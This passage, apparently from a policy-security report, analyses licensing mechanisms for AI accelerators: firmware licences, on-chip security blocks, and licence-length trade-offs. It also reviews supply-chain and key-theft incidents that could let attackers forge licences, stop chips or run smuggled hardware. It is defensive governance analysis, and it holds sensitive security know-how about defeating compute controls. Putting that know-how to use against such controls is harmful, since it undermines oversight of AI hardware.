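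The inference is reasonable but incomplete. The brief attributes these functions to a device called the CEC, which checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start. If the protected memory is in the CEC rather than the GPU, the licensing firmware would need some way to write to it. Petrie also says he doesn't know how much room is left.

He roughly estimates that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. He thinks the work would probably be simpler than NVIDIA's cryptocurrency limiter, which had to recognise a particular workload. The comparison is fair for detection, but NVIDIA undid its own limiter by releasing a signed driver that left it out, and a signed firmware release without the licence check would undo the licensing in the same way.

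Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also describe firmware licensing as easy and possible within a year, but they take the figure from Petrie, so this adds little support for his estimate. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to 4 years is for hardware hardened against a determined owner, so it doesn't contradict Petrie's. In April 2026, though, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still cited an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Petrie also made his estimate without access to the chips' internal designs, which NVIDIA does not publish.

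Owners of chips already in use have no reason to install firmware that can stop a working machine. Petrie proposes that governments compel the update if the law allows it. If it doesn't, the US could make the update a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, or NVIDIA could make it a condition of the warranty. Either incentive could persuade a university or a cloud company, but neither would affect someone who already holds smuggled H100s and never intended to buy openly or claim on a warranty.

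After the update, running the scheme could be fairly routine. The laboratory's administrator would collect the eight chip identifiers and send them to the regulator through a web portal or by email. The regulator would decide whether to grant the licences and sign any it granted, and the chipmaker's existing servers could distribute them. Petrie doesn't want chipmakers to make this decision, because they might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity.

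### Thousands of switches inside one chip

The firmware design relies on a single licence check, so an attacker with the right equipment who defeats it has a fully working H100. Petrie's 2025 design replaces that check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread through the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits next to them.

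Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs. One of Petrie's examples is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the block has no permission, it stops routing packets, and any computation that depends on them goes wrong. Other blocks might control part of the circuitry for addition.

Each block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip collects the nonces from all its blocks. The owner sends them to the authority, which signs a separate licence for each one. Each block checks the signature on its own licence, adds the permitted amount to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it authorises. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

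The random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. If the numbers are 128 bits long, the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 10^-25, even after 36 trillion licences. The blocks therefore need no fuses to record past licences. They also contain no secret that an attacker could extract, because checking a signature requires only the authority's public key, which the manufacturer builds permanently into the circuit.

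If a key is permanent and the authority loses every copy of the matching secret key, nobody can issue another valid licence, and the chips will stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Anyone who stole the secret key could license any chip.

Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie budgets 40,000 transistors per block. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random-number generator and other parts are small by comparison. He concedes that fitting the blocks in could still complicate the chip's physical layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate users from using the chip.

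Communication may be a bigger problem than size. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal, and notes that this may worry security staff at air-gapped sites, who would have to let the data leave. His figure fits a chip with several hundred blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks, each using a 16-byte number, would send 160 kilobytes, giving a compromised chip more room to hide stolen data. If 100,000 such chips renewed weekly, the authority would have to produce about 1,650 signatures every second, which means keeping its signing key in constant use.

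*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this arrangement with FlexHEG's single guarantee processor. Spreading the blocks out provides redundancy but leaves each one physically exposed, without a protective boundary. A single processor in an enclosure is easier to protect, but it is also the only thing an attacker has to defeat. Petrie argues for the blocks because physical attacks on any one circuit are unreliable, and repeating such an attack thousands of times on each of 10,000 chips would be very expensive. This seems right for attacks that require delicate work on every block. A design error common to all the blocks could let an attacker avoid that work, so he suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

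Unlike the firmware design, the security-block design needs a new generation of chips. It also makes restarting after a power cut harder. A chip running the 2024 firmware could restart with a spare licence from local storage, but a chip with security blocks starts with zero allowance and fresh random numbers, so it needs a new exchange with the authority. If a data centre lost power while the licence service was down, none of its chips would restart, however much time they had left before the cut.

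### Slowing a chip down, or stopping only part of its work

A chip without a licence need not stop completely. Kulp and colleagues divide any licensing scheme into licences, meters and "throttling actions". A throttling action can shut a chip off, reduce its capacity, or affect only one function, such as memory transfers.

Suppose an unlicensed H100 ran at 1% of its normal speed. A job that usually takes a week would take almost two years, so the chip would be practically useless for most research. But a running job could still save its results, and an administrator could test the machine while waiting for a renewal. The regulator would give up some control, because ten thousand smuggled chips at 1% would provide as much computing as 100 licensed ones. That is far too little to train a leading model but enough to run smaller ones.

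A narrower licence would disrupt honest users less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could require a licence only for particular actions, such as a very large training run, and that an authority would grant it after the developer passed an audit. If the licence service failed, the laboratory could keep running its forecasts and only large training runs would stop. The chip would be fail-closed for the dangerous work and fail-open for everything else, which is what a regulator would ideally want. However, the chip would have to recognise a large training run. Petrie's clock-cycle licence is quick to build because it avoids that problem. Throttling the links between chips when a licence expires might be a workable compromise, since single chips would remain useful.

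*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* objects that existing proposals treat control as all or nothing, are aimed at people who should not have the chip, and do little about a dangerous AI model running on hardware that its developer owns legally. Expiring licences do have this last limitation, because the developer's chips would hold valid licences, and the regulator would have to learn of the danger and then wait for them to expire.

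The most similar commercial scheme is Intel On Demand, a subscription for extra server-chip features, which both O'Gara and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent. But an Intel customer who can't obtain a licence still has a working processor and lacks only the extra feature, whereas a processor built to Petrie's designs would compute nothing without a licence. Intel On Demand therefore offers little evidence about how customers would cope with fail-closed chips.

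### How long a licence should last

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a licence should be, but note that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals. To compare sizes, let L be the length of a licence in days, and suppose that chips run continuously, their renewal dates are evenly spread, and each chip renews only when its licence expires.

If licences last L days and their expiry times are spread evenly, a licence service failure of D days, where D is no more than L, halts a share D/L of the fleet because those chips' licences expire during the outage. With weekly licences, a one-day outage halts 1/7 of the chips, or about 14%. In a fleet of 10,000, that is about 1,430 chips, each idle for half a day on average.

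If the service works but the regulator refuses to renew licences, the chips have anywhere from zero to L days left, so the average chip runs for another L/2 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe licensing as a pause button for AI development, but with weekly licences the average chip would run for another 3.5 days and the last would stop after 7.

Chips could instead renew halfway through each licence, resetting the time left to the full L days. A chip on weekly licences would then always have between 3.5 and 7 days left. No chip would halt during the first 3.5 days of an outage, but stopping a chip by refusing renewal would take 5.25 days on average.

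| Licence length | Share halted by a one-day outage (renewal at expiry) | Average delay after a refusal (renewal at expiry) | Longest outage that halts no chips (renewal at half-term) | Average delay after a refusal (renewal at half-term) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 0.5 days | 0.5 days | 0.75 days |
| 7 days | 14% | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 5.25 days |
| 30 days | 3% | 15 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
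| 90 days | 1% | 45 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

Early renewal works better than the weekly row suggests, because the regulator can shorten the licence at the same time. With a licence of 4 days and 16 hours, renewed at half-term, the average delay after a refusal is again 3.5 days. But a one-day outage now halts no chips, and the service can be down for 2 days and 8 hours before any stop. This schedule requires three times as many renewals, which hardly matters for a laboratory with an automatic connection, but at an air-gapped site someone would have to carry files in and out every other day or so.

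No renewal schedule fully removes the conflict between tolerating outages and shutting chips down quickly. A chip that can run for three days without a new licence when the server is broken can also run for three days after the regulator refuses to renew its licence. The regulator could send a message telling the chip that renewal was refused, but the owner would block it, just as they would block a stop command. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences lasting days, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite link or by physically carrying storage devices.

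The share D/L also understates the harm to a large training run. In a cluster of 10,000 chips with evenly spread weekly licences, about one licence expires every minute. Because the chips constantly exchange data, losing one could stall the whole run within about a minute of an outage starting. The operator would do better to renew all the licences together. A one-day outage at a random time would then have a 1-in-7 chance of overlapping the renewal and stopping the entire cluster, and would otherwise do no harm. A power cut might synchronise the licences anyway, since all the chips would start new ones when the power returned.

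### Spare licences

All these figures assume that owners have no licences in reserve. Under Petrie's 2024 design, an owner could save some, and each spare would add L days both to the outage a chip can survive and to the time it keeps running after a refusal. Suppose every chip has four spare weekly licences and renews at expiry. No chip would halt during the first 28 days of an outage, but chips would also run for an average of 31.5 days after a refusal. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needed 29 days for a training run of 10^25 operations, so its owner could start such a run on the day of the refusal and probably finish it.

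To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. The regulator could still allow one spare. With weekly licences, a spare would protect owners from outages of up to 7 days, but it would raise the average delay between a refusal and shutdown to 10.5 days. That delay would probably be acceptable for a stolen server, though the thief would get a week or two of use. It seems too long for an emergency in which a developer has to stop training at once.

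The spare licences in Petrie's sample design would also never go out of date, because each specifies a number of cycles and no calendar date. An owner could keep a chip switched off for a year and then run it on an old licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, describes an offline licence with both a usage budget and an expiry date. This would make old spares unusable, but the chip would need a clock that its owner cannot set back.

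Petrie's security blocks make licences harder to save up, without needing a clock, because each licence works with only one random number. An owner could still request more allowance than the chip needed and let it build up. But the authority would see every request, and the reserve would disappear the next time the chip lost power.

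## Attacks on the sending side: build systems, signing keys and update servers

The chips in all these designs act on any file with a valid signature, so an attacker who can get a false file signed could control other people's chips remotely. How much control the attacker gains depends on the type of file.

A forged permission is a false operating licence. Someone with smuggled H100s would install one willingly, so the forger needs only the regulator's signing key. The regulator might not find out for a long time, because the chips keep running.

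A forged restriction is a false policy or stop command, such as a policy version 9 that cuts the laboratory's limit to zero. A hostile government or an extortionist might want to send one. The laboratory has no reason to help install it, so the forger also has to deliver the file, perhaps through the server that supplies the laboratory's updates. The laboratory would notice quickly, because its work would stop.

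An attacker who can replace the chips' firmware could make it skip the licence check, halt every chip on a chosen date or copy out a customer's data. Under Petrie's 2024 design, anyone who can sign firmware could also replace the regulator's public key inside it, and the chips would then accept the attacker's licences. Petrie's later security blocks resist this because their key is permanent.

For the 2024 design, the possibilities are roughly these:

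| What the attacker controls | Forged permission | Forged restriction | Replaced firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's source code or build system | Yes, through new firmware | Yes, through new firmware | Yes, if the chipmaker signs the result |
| Chipmaker's firmware key | Yes, through new firmware | Yes, through new firmware | Yes |
| Regulator's key | Yes | Yes | No |
| Update or licence server, but no key | No | No, but the attacker can withhold licences until chips stop | No |

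### Source code and insiders

An update begins as source code. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of xz with a backdoor hidden among the test files. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor before it reached most stable Linux systems, while investigating why logins had become slightly slow.

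An attacker can also take over an honest developer's account. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the finished release files of a cloud company's command-line tool with a program that steals passwords and keys. Researchers say the attacker compromised the account in March, and the article appeared in October.

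Someone with this kind of access at a chipmaker could alter a few lines of code so that every updated chip accepts a second regulator key. Petrie mentions a backdoor added by an employee as an alternative to stealing the firmware key. An insider at the regulator would have less power over the chip but an easier job, because a licence for a smuggled H100 looks the same as any other licence.

The usual defence is to have a second person review each change. Petrie also wants auditors and security testers from outside the chipmakers, because a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs down and not disturbing its customers. Outside review would make a crude backdoor much harder to slip in, but it is less reliable against a patient attacker. Anyone could inspect the xz code, yet Freund found the backdoor by investigating a slow login. Reviewers would also have to repeat the work for every firmware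 release.

### The build system

A build system turns source code into the file that a chip or computer runs. In December 2020, investigators disclosed that attackers had planted a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management program sold by the US company SolarWinds.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the backdoor got there. The attackers put a program on the build system that waited for an Orion build to start and then replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor. They added safeguards to keep the build from failing and alerting the developers. After the build, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, the program restored the original file, so a developer who looked at the source code would have seen nothing wrong.

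SolarWinds then digitally signed the component containing the backdoor, according to FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign. According to FireEye's report, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, the backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks and could then transfer files, reboot the machine and disable system services. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers sent further malware only to the few hundred that interested them, according to SecurityWeek. They had probably been inside SolarWinds' systems since September 2019, more than a year before the disclosure.

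If an attacker did the same to NVIDIA's firmware, the laboratory's H100s would pass secure boot because NVIDIA itself had signed the file. Attestation would probably pass too, because the hospital in the earlier example fetches its list of expected hashes from NVIDIA, which would have computed them from the compromised firmware. The attacker could then stop only one company's chips, which would make the cause hard to find.

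In a newer case with much the same pattern, Kaspersky (2026) found that the official website of DAEMON Tools, a program that emulates disk drives, had distributed altered installers signed with a valid developer certificate since 8 April. The attack went unnoticed for about a month. The Hacker News' *DAEMON Tools Supply Chain Attack Compromises Official Installers with Malware* (2026) reports several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries, but the attackers sent a second backdoor to only about a dozen machines. Help Net Security's *Attackers compromised Daemon Tools software to deliver backdoors* (2026) reports that the developer later said someone had altered packages in its build environment. SolarWinds remains the more useful case for chip designers because investigators worked out exactly what happened during the build.

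Reproducible builds are the defence best suited to this attack. The chipmaker sets up its tools so that the same source code always produces the same file. An independent builder then compiles the source and checks that the hash of the result matches the hash of the released file. In the SolarWinds case the hashes would have differed, unless the attackers had also compromised the independent builder.

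Outsiders can rebuild the firmware and compare it with NVIDIA's copy only if they have the source code, and NVIDIA keeps much of that secret. NVIDIA could let an auditor rebuild the firmware under a confidentiality agreement. Even then, the comparison would miss a backdoor in the source code, or one added by a compiler that both builders used, because it would appear in both copies. The comparison also has to happen before the chips install the update, which an ordinary secure boot check doesn't require.

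### Signing keys

On 23 February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ attacked NVIDIA and took about 1 terabyte of data. According to Threatpost, the stolen data included hardware schematics, firmware, drivers, and email accounts and password hashes for more than 71,000 employees. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reports that the group demanded that NVIDIA remove the mining limits from its RTX 30 graphics cards.

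The stolen files included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign its Windows drivers and programs. One had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with either, according to a security specialist quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* attributes this to a Windows rule that treats certificates issued before 29 July 2015 more leniently. Within days, researchers found malware with NVIDIA's signature.

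The stolen certificates were for Windows. A GPU checks its firmware against other keys, so the theft did not by itself let anyone sign firmware for an H100. But it showed that a key's expiry date protects a device only if the device enforces it, which an AI chip without a trustworthy clock would have trouble doing.

In 2026, attackers obtained certificates in other companies' names without stealing their existing keys. That April, someone contacted the support desk of DigiCert, which issues code-signing certificates, and sent malware disguised as a customer's screenshot. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) describes how the attacker took over two support machines and found codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. A code and an approved order were enough to collect the certificate.

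DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, including 27 it tied to the attacker. It had contained one machine within a day but missed the other for almost two weeks. It called itself "lucky" that an outside researcher had reported the misuse. The security company Expel attributed the breach to part of a Chinese cybercrime group known for targeting gambling and gaming businesses, according to The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026). A government trying to free its smuggled chips would presumably have more resources than this group.

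A chip regulator would also have a support desk. An attacker who took over an official's computer might be able to approve licences for smuggled H100s, and the signing system would sign them as usual.

Some keys are insecure from the start. Google researchers found that AMD, which also makes AI accelerators, had protected its processors' microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor) with an example key printed in a public standard. This let the researchers create updates that the processors accepted. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) say in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that AMD used the key from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation. AMD has since issued microcode updates.

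Matrosov and Pagani, of the firmware-security company Binarly, also found manufacturers storing private keys without encryption or behind easily guessed passwords. They recommend hardware security modules (HSMs), separate devices that create signatures but never release the key. An HSM prevents a thief from copying the key, but an attacker can still submit false files for it to sign. For example, SolarWinds would have signed the tampered Orion build whether or not it used an HSM.

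Licence-signing keys are more exposed to attack than firmware-signing keys. A chipmaker can keep its firmware key offline and bring people together to sign each release. A licence key is in constant use, so a computer must be able to reach it, and whoever controls that computer can request signatures. The regulator could cap the number of licences per day, which would limit the damage from a brief intrusion.

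### Revoking a key that is in the hardware

Hackers stole firmware keys from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, in 2023. The extortion group Money Message claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of data and demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. The group then began publishing the files.

The leaked MSI files contained 27 keys for signing MSI's firmware, affecting 57 products, and four keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot that checks the first firmware a PC runs. Matrosov and Pagani count 116 MSI devices affected by the Boot Guard keys. Binarly's earlier *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) gave 166. These appear to be counts of models, in which case far more individual machines would be affected. Another leaked key affected 14 devices from several manufacturers. Binarly checked MSI's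 published firmware and found no sign that the attackers had planted malicious code in it.

Boot Guard stores a hash of the manufacturer's public key in fuses. Alex Matrosov, the founder of Binarly, said in Duo's *Intel BootGuard firmware signing keys found in MSI data leak* that the hash is "baked into the hardware root of trust". MSI could make a new key, but it could not change the fuses in machines it had already sold, so those machines would keep trusting the stolen one. Binarly said revoking such a key can take years or be impossible by design. Two years later, its team was still finding new firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys.

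In 2025 Binarly confirmed a similar leak at Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands. Clevo had left two private Boot Guard keys in a firmware package that anyone could download. Binarly matched them to 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices. Clevo removed the package, but by October it had not announced a remedy, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025). An attacker would still need a way to write to a machine's firmware storage, which the owner of a smuggled AI chip already has.

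In October 2026, Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, said it would destroy 18,835 unsold devices that contained a stolen key. The devices use this key to prove that they are genuine and can store it only once (The Hacker News, *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key*, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, scrapping the same number of H100s would cost about $565 million.

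AI chips can be more flexible than this, since Caliptra and the H100 both provide for key revocation. But a maker can switch to a spare key only if the thief didn't take the spares too. The maker also has to decide how many chips should share a key. Matrosov and Pagani point out that fewer keys are easier to protect, but losing one affects more devices.

A revocation also has to reach each device. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) describes malware that gets past secure boot on patched Windows machines that lack the list of programs they should no longer trust. Matrosov and Pagani found that the version of this list distributed by the industry's standards body lacked entries that Microsoft's version contained, which left devices using it open to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

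If a thief steals the regulator's key under Petrie's 2024 design, revoking the key protects honest owners from sabotage but does little about smuggled chips that already accept it. The regulator makes a new key, and NVIDIA releases firmware containing the new public key. Once a laboratory with eight H100s installs that firmware, forged restrictions no longer work on its chips. A smuggler who runs chips on forged licences keeps the old firmware, so the licences still work.

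The change could cause trouble even for honest owners, because their chips would reject licences signed with the new key until they had the new firmware. If licences lasted a week and owners held no spares, the regulator would have at most a week to get every owner to update before chips began to stop. It could keep issuing licences under the old key for longer, but chips waiting for the update would still accept the thief's files.

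### Update servers

On 2 November 2026, an attacker put false updates on the server that distributes cPGuard, a security program for web-hosting computers. The upload took five minutes. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that over the next 70 minutes or so, about 2,950 customer servers automatically installed the false update and ran it with full privileges. The update collected passwords and access keys and left a backdoor.

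OPSShield, the company that makes cPGuard, revoked the stolen upload key and released a clean update that removes the backdoor. It had not yet established how the attacker got the key. The attacker had also taken control of the company's billing and licensing server, and OPSShield began reissuing every customer's licence keys. OPSShield says about ten hours passed between the first probe and the false update.

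Attackers had tampered with updates for AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program, for even shorter periods. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) reports that they altered files on the update server for five to ten minutes on three confirmed occasions between May and July 2026. Any copy of the program that checked for updates in those minutes installed a backdoor. The program verified a checksum, but the checksum was in the same unsigned file that named the download, so the attackers could change both. AOMEI said it had fixed its servers, but this did not help the computers already affected.

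An H100 would reject a false update of this kind because the server doesn't hold NVIDIA's signing key, so signed firmware protects well against a compromised server. But if chips rely on expiring licences, an attacker could do serious damage without forging anything, by blocking the licence server.

NVIDIA's customers also have some protection because they choose when to install firmware. If a malicious release had a valid signature, many customers would still not have installed it 70 minutes later, and some would hear of the problem before installing it. A regulator would remove this protection if it made updates automatic to stop owners from delaying a new policy. A compromise would be to install new policy numbers automatically but release firmware gradually, starting with a small number of chips.

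### Dividing the power to sign

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, is designed to limit what attackers can do with each key they steal, on the assumption that they will eventually steal some. It divides signing among four roles. The "root" role lists the keys that devices should accept for every role. The "targets" role signs the hashes of the update files. The "snapshot" role signs a list of the current versions, so an attacker can't combine old and new parts. The "timestamp" role frequently signs a short-lived statement identifying the latest list, so a device can tell when someone is withholding updates from it.

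The timestamp key has to be online, but a thief who took only that key could not introduce a false file. The operators can keep the root keys offline and use them to replace any other key. Each role can also use a threshold signature, which needs at least k of n key holders to sign. If firmware required three of five signatures, an attacker who stole one key or bribed one employee could not sign a false update.

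It would make sense to sign licences and policies for AI chips with separate keys as well. The licence key would be used often, which would make it the most exposed to attack. If chips accepted it only for permissions lasting up to a week, someone who stole it could run smuggled chips but could not send restrictions to anyone else's. The policy key would be used only a few times a year and could stay offline.

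TUF does not protect against a poisoned build, because five people can all sign a malicious file in good faith. To prevent this, at least some of them would have to rebuild the firmware themselves before signing. The timestamp role also depends on a clock. A chip still needs some permanent starting point for trust, so a thief who collected enough root keys would put its maker in much the same position as MSI.

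### Public logs of signed releases

A public log records every signed release. People can add entries, but nobody can secretly remove them. Web browsers already rely on such logs, called Certificate Transparency logs, for the certificates that identify websites.

The value of Certificate Transparency logs became clear in October 2026, when a researcher proved that eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, provided no security. The secret number in one of them was 4, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Anyone could have worked out the keys since April 2025 and used them to impersonate websites. The logs contained no false certificates, so Hackaday concluded that modern browsers had never been at risk. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates within three hours, but other devices will take much longer. Two of the eight keys were for signing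 software, which Certificate Transparency does not cover, so its logs cannot rule out misuse of those two.

A chip could refuse any firmware, policy or licence that came without proof that it was recorded in a public log. Someone with a stolen key would then have to publish each forgery, and the regulator could search the log for licences it had never issued. This would address the main problem with forged permissions, that nobody notices them. The proof could be sent with the file, so even an air-gapped chip could check it. Publishing every licence might reveal how many chips a company runs, but the log could hold hashes instead.

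The log would make a malicious file visible but wouldn't stop it, because the chip would accept the file as soon as it was logged. A compulsory wait of, say, three days would give people time to object, but it would also delay urgent security fixes, and the chip would need a clock to enforce it. Someone would also have to recognise the file as malicious. The compromised Orion update would have looked normal in a log, because SolarWinds had released it. Logs and reproducible builds work better together, because the log identifies the exact file outsiders should try to rebuild.

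### Adding a regulator's key

Today, someone who wants to sign false firmware for H100s has to attack NVIDIA. If a regulator received its own key for licences and policies, an attacker could target either organisation. With the regulator's key, the attacker could stop other people's chips or license smuggled ones, but could not replace the firmware. NVIDIA's key would remain as powerful as before, however carefully the regulator guarded its own. If each key had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the other, the chance of losing at least one that year would be almost 4%.

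Requiring both signatures would reverse this, because a thief would need both keys. The rule would have to cover every kind of file. If firmware needed two signatures but a policy needed only the regulator's, a thief with only the regulator's key could still shut down the laboratory.

Under joint signing, NVIDIA could not release an urgent security fix until the regulator had signed it, and if either organisation lost its key, nobody could update the chips. The second signature would also add little protection if the regulator signed whatever NVIDIA sent, so the regulator would need its own engineers, or an auditor, to rebuild each release. NVIDIA would need some basis for refusing a false licence, although Petrie wants to keep chipmakers out of licensing decisions.

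Petrie suggests that several regulators could sign each licence, or that a chip could require signatures from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. This would protect against the theft of one regulator's key and leave NVIDIA out of the decision. But in his firmware design, NVIDIA alone would sign the file containing all the regulators' public keys. A thief with NVIDIA's key could replace all of those keys, so the regulators would have to sign the firmware too.

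## Attacks on the receiving side: servers, chips and the checks they make

An update with a valid signature still has to pass through the laboratory's network, the server's host computer and the management controller before a chip checks it. An outsider might interfere with the update along this route to stop the laboratory's H100s or corrupt their results. The laboratory itself might interfere to keep its chips running without the regulator's limits.

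Chipmakers have mostly prepared for attacks by outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has historically protected users' data and secrets, whereas a chip that enforces rules has to treat its own user as a possible attacker. A laboratory attacking its own chips is also much better placed than an outside hacker, because it has every password and plenty of time, and it can open the server and ruin a chip or two while learning how to defeat the rest.

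A defence against one of these attackers can help the other. The laboratory is best protected against a hacker when it fully controls its machines, because it can then wipe them, reinstall firmware it trusts and replace suspect parts. An owner trying to escape a policy would use the same powers. If the designer removes them, the laboratory has to wait for NVIDIA or the regulator to repair its chips after an attack.

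### The management controller

In March 2025 the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, the management-controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker could exploit it over the network to skip the login and take full control. In its database entry *CVE-2024-54085*, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10 on the newer standard scale and 9.8 on the older one.

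Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists what an intruder could then do, including altering firmware, permanently damaging hardware with excessive voltage, and restarting servers endlessly. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and its scenario of thousands of servers restarting at once is hypothetical. But on 25 June 2025 CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. According to Eclypsium, it was the first management-controller flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, gives 16 July as the deadline for applying a fix or, if none was available, stopping use of the product.

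AMI supplies many companies, so one mistake reached them all, and each had to prepare its own fix. NetApp (2025) found the flaw in some of its storage machines but not in others with different firmware versions. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) announced corrected firmware for four groups of servers and motherboards in late April, and owners then had to install it.

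AI servers have had similar problems. SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors* describes nine earlier flaws in AMI's software on NVIDIA's DGX servers, one of them critical. NVIDIA's security team calls management controllers a "potential compromise plane".

An attacker who controls the laboratory's management controller couldn't forge a policy, because the chips check the regulator's signature. But the attacker could discard new licences before they reached the chips, or switch off the power. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping management controllers on a separate network with no route to the internet, though weekly licences would give them a reason to open one. The laboratory could instead download licences on another computer and copy them across, but this would add work every week.

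### From the controller to the GPUs, and back

In servers like the laboratory's, the eight GPUs share a board with its own management controller. A UAE Cyber Security Council alert describes a flaw, rated 8.1, in boards for the H100's generation. Someone with administrator rights on the server's controller could gain the same rights on the GPU board's controller, then tamper with data or stop the machine. A second flaw, rated 6.8, let an ordinary GPU user write to a setting that should have been inaccessible, which could also stop the machine. NVIDIA fixed both in firmware 1.6.0. It later fixed a similar path between the two controllers, CVE-2025-23337, on its newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems.

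AMD's MI300X accelerator had a related security problem that let a privileged attacker delete files from its management controller or crash the controller's services, according to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025). A GPU firmware update fixed this.

None of these flaws, as the notices describe them, let anyone run unsigned firmware on the GPU itself. The severity scores can still be misleadingly low when the attacker is an owner trying to escape a policy. The scoring system lowers a score when an attack requires administrator rights, because few outsiders have them, but the laboratory has them as the server's owner.

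Attackers can also start from the GPU and take over the host computer. The Hacker News reports a 2026 finding called GPUBreach, in which an ordinary program did this by causing errors in the GPU's memory and then exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver. The demonstration used GDDR6, a type of memory common in gaming and workstation cards. The H100 uses a different type, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. But on a shared machine with this weakness, someone renting a GPU could reach the computer that handles everyone's licences and updates.

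### Signature checks that fail

If the chip reliably rejected unsigned firmware, an attacker could compromise all of these controllers and still not change the policy. But *FAARM* (2025) finds that the internal controllers in Arm's Mali GPUs, a family common in phones, typically accept firmware from the host computer without verifying it. Anyone who controlled the host of such a chip could replace firmware that contained a policy. *FAARM* proposes having the most privileged part of the main processor check the firmware's signature first. The H100 already checks firmware signatures at start-up.

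AMD's microcode flaw, CVE-2024-56161, shows that a chip can accept the wrong code even when it has a check. The cause was the example key described earlier. AMD rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and lists server processors from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series as affected. An attacker needed administrator rights on the machine to use the flaw, and could then defeat the protection that hides a cloud customer's data from the company running the server. The attacker could be that company, just as the operator could be the attacker under a use policy.

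Google's researchers reported the problem on 25 September 2024 and AMD had a fix by 17 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability*. They kept it secret until 3 February 2025 so that customers could install the fix first. AMD did not add its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list of affected products until April.

The repair has caused difficulties for some honest owners. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix needs new start-up firmware from the company that made the server or motherboard. Machines without it can't verify AMD's newer microcode, so updated versions of Ubuntu give them the last compatible microcode, from October 2025, and they miss later fixes. If an AI chip stopped whenever its firmware was out of date, as CNAS proposed, a repair like AMD's would shut down the chips of honest owners whose suppliers were slow to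 release new firmware.

AMD's fix appears in the processor's attestation report, so a cloud customer can refuse to use a machine that lacks it. A regulator could likewise refuse to license an AI chip that hasn't been fixed. This would pressure owners who hadn't yet exploited the flaw to install the fix, but not owners who had already used the flaw to remove the licence check, because their chips would run without a licence.

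### The version counter

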